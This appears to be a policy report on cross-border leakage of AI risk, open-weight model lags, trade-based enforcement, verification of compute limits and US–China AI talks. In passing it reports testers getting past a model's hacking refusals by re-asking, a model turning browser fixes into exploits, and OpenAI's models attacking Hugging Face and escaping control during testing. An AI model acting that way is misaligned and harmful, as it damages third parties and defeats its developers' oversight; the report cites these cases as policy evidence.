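Suppose AI is expected to cause $1,000 billion of damage worldwide, a quarter of it in the country that has 90 percent of frontier AI. At 10 percent leakage, that country's rule prevents $405 billion of damage worldwide, including $101 billion at home. If compliance costs $20 billion, the rule benefits the country as long as the AI lead it loses is worth less than $81 billion. Officials who value that lead at $150 billion will reject the rule, even though it would spare the rest of the world about $300 billion of damage.

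Leakage makes a country more likely to refuse to regulate. At 60 percent leakage, the benefit at home falls to $45 billion, and the country will refuse if its lead is worth more than $25 billion. The lead also shrinks faster, because the activity that moves abroad strengthens its rivals.

When a country loses its lead over a rival, the rival gains much of what the country loses. A world government would leave most of that loss out when deciding whether to regulate, but a national government has to count it. No one can look up the value of a lead, but Associated Press' *China closes AI technology gap with the U.S* (2026) describes the United States and China as racing to build more powerful models while voicing their own concerns about the risks, which suggests that both governments value a lead highly.

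In climate policy, the lead matters less and the small share of the benefit matters more, as in the example of ten identical countries that each bore a tenth of the damage. The EU has cut its emissions anyway, partly because burning less coal cleans its air and reduces its fuel imports, and partly in the hope that others will follow. The test is therefore better at predicting whether a country will be reluctant to act alone than whether it will refuse to.

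### Carbon leakage and Europe's border charge

Emissions leak in two main ways. A European steelworks that pays for its emissions may lose orders to one in India or Turkey that pays less or nothing. And when Europeans burn less oil and coal, world prices fall, so people elsewhere burn more.

Economists who model these effects usually find modest leakage. In 2014 Frédéric Branger and Philippe Quirion collected 310 estimates from 25 studies. Without a border charge, leakage ranged from about 5 to 25 percent, with a mean of 14 percent. With a border charge, the mean fell to 6 percent.

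Researchers who looked for leakage from the EU Emissions Trading System in actual data have found even less. In 2019, Helene Naegele and Aleksandar Zaklan reported no evidence of it in the trade of European manufacturers. Antoine Dechezleprêtre and colleagues reached the same conclusion in 2022, using emissions that more than a thousand multinational companies had reported by region. However, Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr found signs of leakage under the Kyoto Protocol. They estimated in 2015 that countries with Kyoto targets had increased the carbon embodied in their imports from countries without targets by about 8 percent.

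The European results come from years when allowances were cheap and factories received most of them free. Allowances now cost more than €70 a tonne and fewer are free, so companies have a stronger reason to move production out of the EU. The EU therefore introduced a charge on imports, the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism. It took full effect in January 2026, after a trial period in which importers only had to report emissions, and covers iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertilisers, hydrogen and electricity.

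An importer must buy a certificate for every tonne of carbon dioxide released in making the goods, at a price that follows the price of EU allowances. At €73 a certificate, the full charge for a tonne of steel whose production released two tonnes of carbon dioxide would be €146. If the steelworks had already paid a carbon price of €20 a tonne at home, the importer would deduct €40 and owe €106. The EU reduces the charge for now because European steelworks still receive some free allowances, and it will phase out both the allowances and the reduction by 2034.

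The deduction gives foreign governments a reason to price carbon themselves, because otherwise Europe collects the money. But the charge does not reduce leakage through fuel prices, and a foreign company can send its cleanest steel to Europe and sell the rest elsewhere.

With average modelled leakage, the bloc in the first example reduces world emissions by 2.6 percent without a border charge and 2.8 percent with one. The bloc's small share of world emissions limits this reduction far more than leakage does.

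For AI the share is large, so leakage matters more. Economists have no comparable estimates of this leakage because binding AI safety rules are so new. The best available approach is to examine each way the risk could escape.

### Moving the company or the training run

A company can respond to a rule by complying, evading it or leaving the market. *AI regulation*, by Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, defines evasion as moving an activity to a more lenient country while still supplying customers in the original one. The paper treats these responses as part of a repeated game in which the government can answer evasion by extending its law abroad. Evasion is difficult for a company that depends on large physical assets, which the state can seize, and much easier for one that sells a digital service.

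Google Books is the best example Lancieri and colleagues give. Google scanned the books in the United States, where it could rely on fair use. Europeans could search the results, but EU copyright law did not cover the scanning because it had happened elsewhere. An AI company could likewise train a model outside Europe and offer it to Europeans. The EU's AI Act requires developers to have a policy for complying with European copyright law, but it is unclear whether that law covers training outside Europe. Lancieri and colleagues conclude that companies have at least an incentive to train their models elsewhere.

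They also observe that companies seldom go to such lengths, partly because governments can extend their laws to what companies do abroad. In 2018, after an appeals court ruled that Microsoft did not have to give American investigators emails stored in Europe, Congress passed the CLOUD Act, which requires American companies to comply with warrants for data wherever they store it. Congress could similarly apply a safety duty to every model that an American company trains, in any country. To avoid the duty, a developer would then have to move the whole company abroad, not just the training run.

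Moving a frontier AI developer to another country would be a much larger undertaking. The company would have to persuade thousands of engineers with scarce skills to emigrate, and it would still need data centres that draw gigawatts of power. American controls on chip exports would also give the US government influence over whether those data centres could get the most advanced chips.

A country might still try to attract a developer. Ireland drew technology companies with low taxes and light regulation, and the Netherlands and Luxembourg matched its incentives. The companies brought well-paid jobs to Ireland while other EU members bore part of the cost. A small state that hosted a frontier developer would likewise receive most of the revenue and bear only a fraction of the risk.

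Threatening to relocate costs a company less than relocating. Lancieri and colleagues write that technology companies invoked the innovation race to press California's governor to veto the state's stricter AI bill in 2024. If legislators weaken a rule because they fear relocation, the rule removes a smaller fraction of the risk even though no company has moved.

### Renting computing power abroad

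A developer can also stay where it is and rent a data centre in another country. Chinese companies have done this on a large scale, which has left them exposed to restrictions on that access. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* reports that the US Commerce Department introduced a new rule in November 2026, while American AI companies clamped down on methods that Chinese developers had long relied on. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) says the rule restricts access to overseas data centres and links it to delays in flagship models such as Z.ai's GLM-5.5.

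Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months. It expects the gap to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

The United States can impose such a rule because American hyperscalers own most of the world's AI compute. An American developer could not easily escape an American law by renting compute abroad, since it would probably still be renting from Amazon, Microsoft or Google. A country without hyperscalers is in a weaker position. If Britain limited training runs in British data centres, a developer in London could quickly rent chips in Virginia instead. Britain would have to place the duty on the developer rather than the data centre, and the developer might then leave the country.

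### Open-weight models

Leakage through open-weight models can happen without any company relocating. If one country stops its developers from offering a dangerous capability, users can download a foreign model that has it.

A developer cannot recall an open-weight model, and anyone who downloads it can remove its safeguards, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI). In AISI's tests, DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, but the testers got past this by asking again a few times.

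Open-weight models are also cheap. In a simulated attack on a company's network, a long run cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with Z.ai's GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with V4-Pro.

Work listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an example from outside a simulation. In October 2026 the researchers reported that GLM-5.3, a newer open-weight model from Z.ai, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks. Firefox's developers had published the fixes but not yet sent them to users. The model succeeded for six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each. An American law on closed models would not have prevented this.

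The US government's voluntary framework places no restrictions on open models after release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*. One former White House adviser told Axios that this could help Chinese open-source companies. The administration has considered other measures, including a rule that would let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. Such a rule would deter American businesses more than criminals, because criminals do not need a reputable host.

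### How far behind the other models are

How quickly a capability leaks depends on how far foreign and open-weight models trail the frontier. Testers usually measure the lag by finding an older leading model with the same scores and comparing the two models' release dates. The main testers are Epoch AI, the British institute and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI published its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* in July 2026.

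| Tester | Models behind the frontier | Skills tested | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models, January to May 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, July 2026 | General | About 6 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4, 2026 | General | About 8 months |
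| Epoch AI | Best Chinese models since 2023 | General | 7 months on average (range 4–14) |

The models in the first five rows are mostly or entirely Chinese, so those rows estimate much the same gap. The estimates differ because the testers used different tasks and periods.

Some of the shorter lag estimates are probably too low, because developers can tune a model to well-known public tests, deliberately or not. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public and private tests and suggests that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on coding, but the model did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a private CAISI test. However, the British institute thinks its setup slightly underestimated what open-weight models can do.

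The lag also varies by skill. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at building web pages in tests by the evaluator Arena. A fellow at the American Enterprise Institute argued that K3 had overturned the usual estimate of a six-to-eight-month lag, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

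K3 had not caught up, however, in hacking, which is among the dangers that most worry regulators. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. In 41 attempts to build an exploit, K3 never ran code of its choice on the target, while the leading models did so about half the time.

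The gap is also not shrinking steadily. The British institute measured a lag in hacking of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 and 4 to 7 months in July 2026, but Epoch AI's October figure is at the upper end of that newer range. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models may fall as much as nine months behind.

Because of these lags, leakage grows over time. Suppose a law keeps every model with a certain hacking skill away from the public. At first, the law removes most of the danger from that skill. Six or seven months later, anyone can download an open-weight model with the same skill, and leakage approaches 100 percent. The illustrative figures of 10 and 60 percent could therefore describe the same law at two dates. The delay is still valuable because it gives defenders with access to the closed models time to find and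 repair weaknesses.

### How long one country can slow the frontier

The lag also limits how much a country can slow AI development alone. Suppose American developers are seven months ahead and a law halves their speed. If Chinese developers continue at full speed, the gap closes by half a month every month and disappears after 14 months. By then American developers have made seven months' worth of progress, so the law has delayed the frontier by seven months. Under a gentler law the lead would last longer, but the total delay would still be seven months, because Chinese developers would then move ahead and the law wouldn't slow them.

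Amodei hoped that pacing would provide an extra year or two. On these figures, the United States acting alone could provide only about half a year. A fixed waiting period before release uses up less of the lead. If every new model had to wait 30 days for testing while its developer kept training the next one, the public lead would shrink by one month in total.

The calculation assumes that Chinese developers would progress just as fast if American developers slowed down. They might not, because some of them use distillation, training their models on the output of leading American ones. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents found increasingly sophisticated ways of doing this. If American developers released weaker models, Chinese developers would have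 less to learn from. Leakage could even be negative, meaning that the rule would reduce risk abroad as well as at home.

People disagree about how much Chinese AI progress depends on copying American models. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that American agencies accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, but that analysts said this was not the only explanation for their progress. The companies have also learned to use their compute more efficiently. An American slowdown would probably slow Chinese developers somewhat, so a country could delay frontier development for longer than the simple calculation suggests.

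### Customers who switch

A safety rule may make a country's models more expensive, slower to arrive or more likely to refuse a request. Some customers will then choose a rival's models. When the US government held back American models in June 2026, Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that such limits could slow American innovation and help Chinese rivals develop and export competing models.

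Software developers can often switch models by changing a few lines of code, and price already gives them a reason to do so. The Chinese model Kimi K3 placed above Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, in Arena's general ranking and cost 40 percent less. But Chinese companies' revenue is still small, and many businesses will not send them confidential data. Fable 5 was unavailable for only 19 days, which was too short to show how many customers would leave permanently.

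The effect on risk depends on which models customers switch to. If 90 of every 100 units of AI use worldwide fall under one country's rule, and each unit carries one unit of risk, a rule that halves the risk of the use it covers would cut it from 90 to 45. But if a tenth of that use, 9 units, moves to equally risky foreign models, the total is 9 units of risk from the use that moved plus 40.5 from the 81 units that stayed, or 49.5. The rule then removes 40.5 units of risk instead of 45, so leakage is 10 percent. If the foreign models are twice as risky, the use that moved carries 18 units of risk, the total is 58.5, and leakage is 30 percent.

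Foreign models may well be riskier to use. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models it tested. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but never refused to develop an exploit when the tester left out the malicious purpose. It is also less capable, which makes it less dangerous in other respects, and few customers are trying to build weapons. But the people with the most reason to leave a well-guarded model are those whose requests it refuses, so even if few customers leave, they could include a large share of the dangerous ones.

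### Market access and the Brussels effect

Regulating alone can shift risk abroad through leakage, but companies and governments elsewhere may also adopt the regulator's rules. A company that wants to sell in a large market may find it cheaper to follow that market's rules everywhere than to make several versions of a product. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the Brussels effect because the EU is the main example. After the EU required USB-C charging ports, Apple put them on new iPhones worldwide. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) reports that the EU's privacy regulation influenced company policies or national laws in at least 120 countries.

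A Brussels effect increases the share in the formula. Suppose the EU has 5 percent of frontier AI and its rules halve the risk with 10 percent leakage. The rules then reduce the world's risk by 2.25 percent. If developers with 60 percent of frontier AI apply the same safeguards everywhere, the reduction is 27 percent. A bloc with almost no frontier developers of its own could therefore reduce risk more than a country with many developers and high leakage.

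Some evidence suggests that this could happen in AI. Training a frontier model is so expensive that a developer would rather do it once, in a way that satisfies its strictest large market. The AI Act covers any company that puts a model on the European market, wherever it trained the model. If the developer sells the same model elsewhere, the tests for dangerous capabilities that it ran to satisfy European officials apply there too. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed a voluntary code of practice that helps developers show that they comply with the Act.

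But companies have also kept products out of Europe. In 2024 Apple and Meta declined to release new AI models there, and Meta complained of an unpredictable regulatory environment. Apple released its features there the following year. Meta also refused to sign the code of practice.

Lancieri and colleagues predict fragmented AI regulation, with occasional cooperation inside blocs, such as one formed by the United States and Europe. They expect neither a Brussels effect nor worldwide harmonisation. A Brussels effect depends on other governments not caring much which standard wins, and no government cared deeply about Apple's old charging port. But many governments see AI as a matter of national security and will resist rules written elsewhere.

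The effect will probably also vary by duty. A safety property that comes from training is part of every copy of the model, so users outside the EU get it too. A filter that blocks dangerous requests is separate software, which a company can switch on in Paris and off in Houston. Models used only inside a company are beyond the effect's reach, so if an American developer lost control of one during research, the EU's threat to close its market would come too late.

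### Certifying countries and restricting trade

Trager and colleagues proposed in 2023 to use market access more systematically. An international AI organisation would set minimum safety standards and certify countries that enforce them. It would inspect governments' regulatory systems instead of individual companies, so a country with frontier developers would not have to show those developers' secrets to foreign inspectors. A country too small to run its own regulator could ask the organisation to monitor its companies.

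A certified country would license frontier models, the companies that train them and large data centres. Data centres could not rent computing power to unlicensed developers. The paper suggests 10^24 operations as an example threshold for models, which is a hundredth of the figure in the American state laws. It says that regulators would have to adjust the threshold as algorithms improved.

Members would enforce the standards by refusing to import products whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and by refusing to export advanced chips or models to those countries. To be certified, each member would have to write these restrictions into its own law. Governments usually hesitate to punish a country that breaks an agreement, because each would rather leave the cost to others. Under this proposal, punishment would be automatic unless members acted to prevent it.

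The model comes from aviation, shipping and banking. The US Federal Aviation Administration checks whether other countries supervise their airlines to international standards, and can bar a country's airlines from the United States if it does not. Ports can detain ships from states with poor safety records. An international body on money laundering publishes lists of countries with weak controls, which makes banks wary of those countries. The Montreal Protocol's ban on trading CFCs with non-members worked similarly.

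The aviation example shows that a single country can start regulating without a treaty if its market is valuable. The United States could allow only developers from countries with adequate safety rules to sell AI services to American businesses. That would protect Americans from some of the leakage and give other governments a reason to regulate. It would not stop people in third countries from using uncertified models, so the effect on worldwide risk would depend on how many governments wanted access to American customers.

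Software is also harder to stop at a border than steel or aeroplanes. A steelworks can report its emissions and let a verifier check them. A car or a medicine carries no trace of the model that helped to design it, and a company can download an uncertified open-weight model without importing any goods. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that controlling software is difficult and say that export rules would have to develop further. They point to forestry, where auditors follow certified timber from the forest to the shop because one plank looks much like another. Auditors could follow AI services in the same way if companies kept records, but a company could easily hide its use of an uncertified model.

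The restrictions are also weaker if an important market stays out. A country that lost access to the United States but could still trade freely with China and the EU might accept the loss. Trager and colleagues concede that if a few key markets left, this could lead other members to drop their compulsory trade restrictions one after another.

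## What still needs agreement between governments

Some AI rules will work only if other governments adopt them too. Because treaties take years to negotiate, diplomats have to choose which rules are worth the effort.

### Sorting the issues

*What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?* (Dennis, Clare and colleagues, 2024) gives four reasons to govern an issue internationally. The first is cross-border externalities, as when a model built in California damages a hospital's computers in Kenya. The second is regulatory arbitrage, in which companies move to a country with laxer rules. The third is that governments differ in capacity, and few employ people who can test a frontier model. The fourth is that national rules may not be interoperable, so software in one country can't read the label that identifies an AI-generated video in another.

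They applied these reasons to nine policy areas and judged how much countries would gain from handling each one internationally.

| Policy area | What a rule might require | Benefit of internationalising it |
|---|---|---|
| Compute-provider oversight | Cloud companies check who rents large amounts of compute | Strong |
| Content provenance | AI-generated content carries a mark of its origin | Strong |
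| Model evaluations | Developers test models for dangerous capabilities | Strong |
| Incident monitoring | Developers report accidents and misuse | Strong |
| Risk management protocols | Developers follow a safety framework | Strong |
| Data privacy | Companies protect personal data | Lower or mixed |
| Data provenance | Developers record where training data came from | Lower or mixed |
| Chip distribution | Governments control who can buy advanced chips | Lower or mixed |
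| Bias mitigation | Developers reduce discrimination by their models | Lower or mixed |

*What should be internationalised in AI Governance?*, a summary by the Centre for Future Generations, one of the organisations behind the study, concludes that governments can handle the four lower-rated areas nationally or with less coordination. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists lost sovereignty, slow negotiations and fewer chances for countries to learn from each other's experiments as drawbacks of international rules. California, the EU and China have each tried a different approach, which might not have been possible if governments had signed a treaty in 2024.

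The need for agreement between governments on chip distribution was rated lower or mixed, and the United States has restricted China's supply of chips without China's agreement. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says that Nvidia's second-tier H200 is still the most advanced chip that China can buy under licence. He adds that Chinese companies have ordered few of them because they are trying to build their own. But the United States needed its allies. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and in 2023 the Dutch and Japanese governments joined the Americans in restricting exports of chipmaking equipment. The rating therefore seems right about a worldwide treaty but too low for a deal among the few countries that supply the industry.

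Compute-provider oversight received a high rating for its need for agreement between governments, which makes sense because developers can rent chips abroad. The rating still looks right for nearly every country except the United States, which needed no agreement for its November 2026 rule on overseas data centres because American companies own most of the world's AI compute. Even with that rule, foreign governments could learn what American developers are training in those data centres only if the United States agreed to share its records.

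None of the nine areas covers limits on how fast companies may develop AI. Such limits would require the most from governments, because each would have to slow down companies that it wants to win.

### Why environmental treaties stay small or shallow

Most economic theory about restraint between governments comes from work on environmental treaties. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), the economist Scott Barrett studied treaties that self-interest alone would sustain, meaning that no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. He found that such treaties tend either to have few members or to achieve little more than the countries would have achieved without them.

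The ten identical countries from the start of this report illustrate a simplified version of his reasoning. Each can avoid one unit of emissions for $3 billion, and every unit does $1 billion of damage in each country. If all ten sign a treaty to cut, each gains $10 billion and pays $3 billion, so it is $7 billion better off. But a country that leaves pays nothing and still gains $9 billion from the others' cuts. More countries leave for the same reason until only four remain, each $1 billion better off. If one of those four left, the other three would pay exactly as much as they gained. They would have no reason to keep cutting, so the country that left would lose its $1 billion. The four countries' cuts leave the world $28 billion better off, compared with $70 billion if all ten cut.

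If cutting a unit costs $8.5 billion, nine of the ten countries will stay in the treaty, because if one left, the remaining eight would lose money by cutting. But even if all ten cut, the world would gain only $15 billion. Many countries sign when a treaty can achieve little. The Montreal Protocol avoided this pattern partly by restricting trade with countries that stayed out.

In a two-country agreement, neither country can leave and keep benefiting from the other's efforts. If China abandoned a pacing agreement, the United States would have no reason to continue alone, and China knows this. Secret cheating by a country that stays in is therefore a more likely cause of failure than the gradual desertion that Barrett described, which is unlikely between two AI powers.

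### Two rivals and many rounds

Suppose the American and Chinese governments decide every quarter whether to restrain their developers. If both restrain them, each gets a payoff of 3, and if both race, each gets 1. If one races while the other holds back, the one that races gets 5 and the other gets 0. If they made this decision only once, each would do better by racing, whatever the other did. When they make it repeatedly, a government that cheats also loses the other's future restraint.

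Game theorists call the payoff from cheating T (temptation), the payoff from joint restraint R (reward) and the payoff from joint racing P (punishment). The discount factor, δ, is the value a player puts on a payoff next round relative to the same payoff now. If δ is 0.9, a payoff of 10 next round is worth 9 now.

Assume that each government restrains its developers until it sees the other cheat, and then races for good. Keeping the agreement is worth R + δR + δ²R and so on, which adds up to R/(1 − δ). Cheating is worth T in the first round and P in every later one, or T + δP/(1 − δ). Keeping the agreement is at least as good as cheating when

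δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the right-hand side is 2/4, or 0.5. A government will keep the agreement if it values the next quarter at least half as much as the present one, which almost any government does.

Verification matters even with only two parties, because the requirement is stricter if cheating takes time to discover. A government that cheats unnoticed for three rounds collects 5 three times before the other responds. The condition then becomes δ³ ≥ 0.5, so δ must be at least 0.79. If the cheating goes unnoticed for six rounds, δ must be at least 0.89.

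A government's discount factor, δ, is the weight it gives next quarter's payoffs relative to this quarter's, and it has to include the chance that there will be a next round. If inspectors take three quarters to expose cheating, governments will keep the agreement only if δ is at least 0.79. Ordinary impatience would not push δ below that, but fear that the race will soon end might. If officials see a 25 percent chance each quarter that one side will gain a lead the other can never close, δ cannot exceed 0.75. They would then keep the agreement only if inspectors exposed cheating within two quarters, which requires a δ of at least 0.71. This is the main reason agreements on AI may be harder to sustain than those on trade or fisheries, where a country that has been cheated can usually recover.

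The payoffs are invented, and the result depends heavily on them. If a government thinks that racing alone carries a serious risk of losing control of its own AI, T, the payoff from racing alone, might be 3.5 instead of 5, and the requirement with prompt detection falls to 0.2. Persuading officials that the danger is real may therefore help an agreement as much as better inspection would.

The model also makes cooperation look more stable than it is. Permanent racing is as consistent with the model as cooperation, so the model doesn't show how governments could get from one to the other. False alarms could also end an agreement. If inspectors had a 5 percent chance each quarter of wrongly reporting a violation, and either side then raced permanently, the agreement would probably collapse within three and a half years. Real governments would investigate first and might forgive a minor breach,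 but forgiving too readily would reduce the penalty for cheating.

### What inspectors could check

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors must check that developers are using their declared chips as they say, and that nobody is using undeclared ones.

The number of AI chips is the easiest thing to check because so few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures almost all advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory these processors need, and only ASML makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) therefore expect that inspectors could follow every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored data centre. If that failed, governments could stop production.

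Chips that companies have already sold are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed about 1.1 million to China without naming the companies, and the rest belonged to a mixture of smaller firms and unknown owners. It had located the buildings that housed only 15 percent of all the chips, though it had looked only for very large sites. Intelligence agencies could do better, but they would have to do much better, because even one percent of the total is about 200,000 chips.

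Satellites help find hidden data centres because the cooling equipment is conspicuous. They reliably reveal sites that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, but may miss smaller ones. 10,000 H100s running at 40 percent of their rated speed would need about nine and a half months to perform 10^26 operations, the threshold at which the American state laws begin to apply. In that time, inspectors would have several chances to hear about the project from an employee or an electricity company. But the same site could perform 10^24 operations in about three days. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, as better algorithms reduce the compute that a dangerous model needs, searching for hidden sites becomes impossible before the other parts of verification do.

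Inspectors at a declared data centre would want to know whether its chips are training a new model or only running finished ones. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) describes a power meter, fitted outside the chips, that can detect training disguised as ordinary use. The best disguise the researchers found escaped detection in about one run in seven after a day, and it required 93 percent more compute to reach the same result, which would be a heavy burden for a country already short of chips.

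*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that a government could also cheat by splitting a large training run among many small data centres, or by blurring the difference between training a model and running one. Reinforcement learning, which has produced much of the recent progress, already blurs this difference to some extent, because models spend much of their time in it generating answers. The paper suggests limiting the speed of the connections between chips, since large training runs need faster connections than finished models do, but it also identifies many drawbacks to this.

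Baker and colleagues describe six separate sources of evidence, so that a cheater would have to defeat all of them. Three are technical: security features built into chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors such as power meters. The others are whistleblower programmes, national intelligence and interviews with staff. Governments could start using these three soon, but the technical ones will probably remain possible to evade until engineers have done much more work on them. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) reports that some experts thought checks built into hardware could be ready for mass production in two years, for tens of millions of dollars, and that others thought they would never work between rival states.

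Inspectors could not determine a model's intentions. The board's scientists judged that current methods for studying the inside of a model were too weak to prove anything about it to another party. Inspectors also could not easily detect a new training method, since a researcher can work it out on a whiteboard. Even METR's staff struggled to interpret what they found inside Anthropic, and Chinese or American inspectors at a rival's laboratory would see less.

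Inspectors who can examine a model may also be able to steal it. One proposed solution is confidential computing, in which the developer supplies the model, the inspectors supply a test, and a protected chip reveals only the result. The UN board cautions that this would probably not withstand every attack by a state. The board also suggests neutral data centres that both sides build and guard together.

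An agreement that limits large training runs would be much easier to check than one that limits research, but it would leave out much of what now makes models more capable.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The two governments are far from inspecting each other's data centres. They began in 2026 by agreeing to talk. Asia Times reports that news of a planned AI dialogue came out on 21 July. OpenAI admitted on the same day that its models had attacked Hugging Face, so the admission is very unlikely to have caused the dialogue.

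President Xi Jinping visited Washington in late September. The White House published a fact sheet on the visit, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), which quotes the fact sheet, the two countries set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and planned another exchange by November. They also agreed to create a communication channel for AI incidents.

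*China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, matches this on both points. However, the White House said both sides had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", while Xinhua used "artificial intelligence" throughout.

Neither text defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is also unclear what each side would have to tell the other. An attack on a Chinese bank by an American company's model would presumably count as an incident, but a model's escape from a test might not if it did no damage. The OpenAI case showed that a narrow definition can exclude the events regulators most need to hear about.

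Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science and technology office, soon wrote that the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as quoted in Stan (2026), *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. The administration has also asked the G20 group of large economies not to govern AI.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and this time accounts differ on what they agreed. Bessent told an American broadcaster the next day that the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) mentions no such agreement. It reports Xi as saying that the countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control, but it records no answer from Trump.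 Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned at the talks that regulation could hamper innovation.

Bessent spoke first of "any military decisions" and then only of major military operations, a narrower scope that would leave out most uses of AI in war. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the arrangement would work. Compliance would be very hard to verify, since an officer who approves a computer's recommendation in two seconds is technically involved in the decision. The arrangement does have a precedent in the November 2024 agreement between Xi and President Joe Biden that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

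So far the US and Chinese governments have committed only to talks and a way to warn each other. These require little of either side and could be valuable in an emergency, but neither slows the race to develop AI. The US Commerce Department issued its rule on overseas data centres only three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

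### Could an agreement on restraint work?

Many Americans think that China would sign an agreement and break it. They can point to the January 2020 trade deal, in which China promised to buy an additional $200 billion of American exports over two years. The economist Chad Bown later calculated that China had bought none of these additional exports. Chinese officials can reply that the United States has left the Paris Agreement twice. Each side's suspicion is reasonable, but on its own it is a reason to include inspections in an agreement rather than to reject one.

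The argument is stronger if one side refuses inspection. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the British policy institute Chatham House, argues that China cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to its models' weights and training processes. Much therefore depends on what inspectors could check without that access. They could count chips and read power meters without seeing a model, but nobody has yet found out whether China would accept even that.

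Wilkinson and colleagues also argue that the United States has no incentive to bind its companies by treaty, because it can regulate them at home. They are right about harms that American rules can prevent, but they overlook that a treaty could also secure Chinese restraint in return for American restraint.

Other critics think the threat is overstated. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, because people and institutions adopt new tools slowly. They expected efforts to stop the spread of AI to concentrate power and make society more brittle, and preferred to strengthen society's defences. In the game, such critics think joint racing is almost as good as joint restraint. If P, the payoff from joint racing, is 2.5 instead of 1, the discount factor needed for cooperation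 rises from 0.5 to 0.8 even with prompt detection. The attack on Hugging Face is some evidence against their view, because it showed that developers can lose control of models they are testing. It did not show that losing control would be catastrophic, and better defences might have stopped the attack.

Wilkinson and colleagues take the danger seriously but expect little progress until a crisis forces governments to act. They note that governments adopted two conventions on nuclear accidents within five months of the 1986 Chernobyl explosion, and that the financial crisis of 2007–08 led to stricter capital requirements for banks. But the response to COVID-19 was disjointed, so they advise governments to prepare now. They recommend drafting treaties that governments could adopt quickly, agreeing in advance on which risks are unacceptable, giving AI safety institutes formal powers in an emergency,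 and building private channels between rival governments.

This is good advice whether or not the prediction is right, but the prediction has weaknesses. A disaster may make governments more hostile instead of more cooperative, particularly if each suspects that the other caused it. With AI, the first disaster large enough to change minds could also be too large to recover from. Negotiators signed the Montreal Protocol before scientists had proved what was destroying ozone over Antarctica, so evidence of danger can sometimes be enough for governments to agree.

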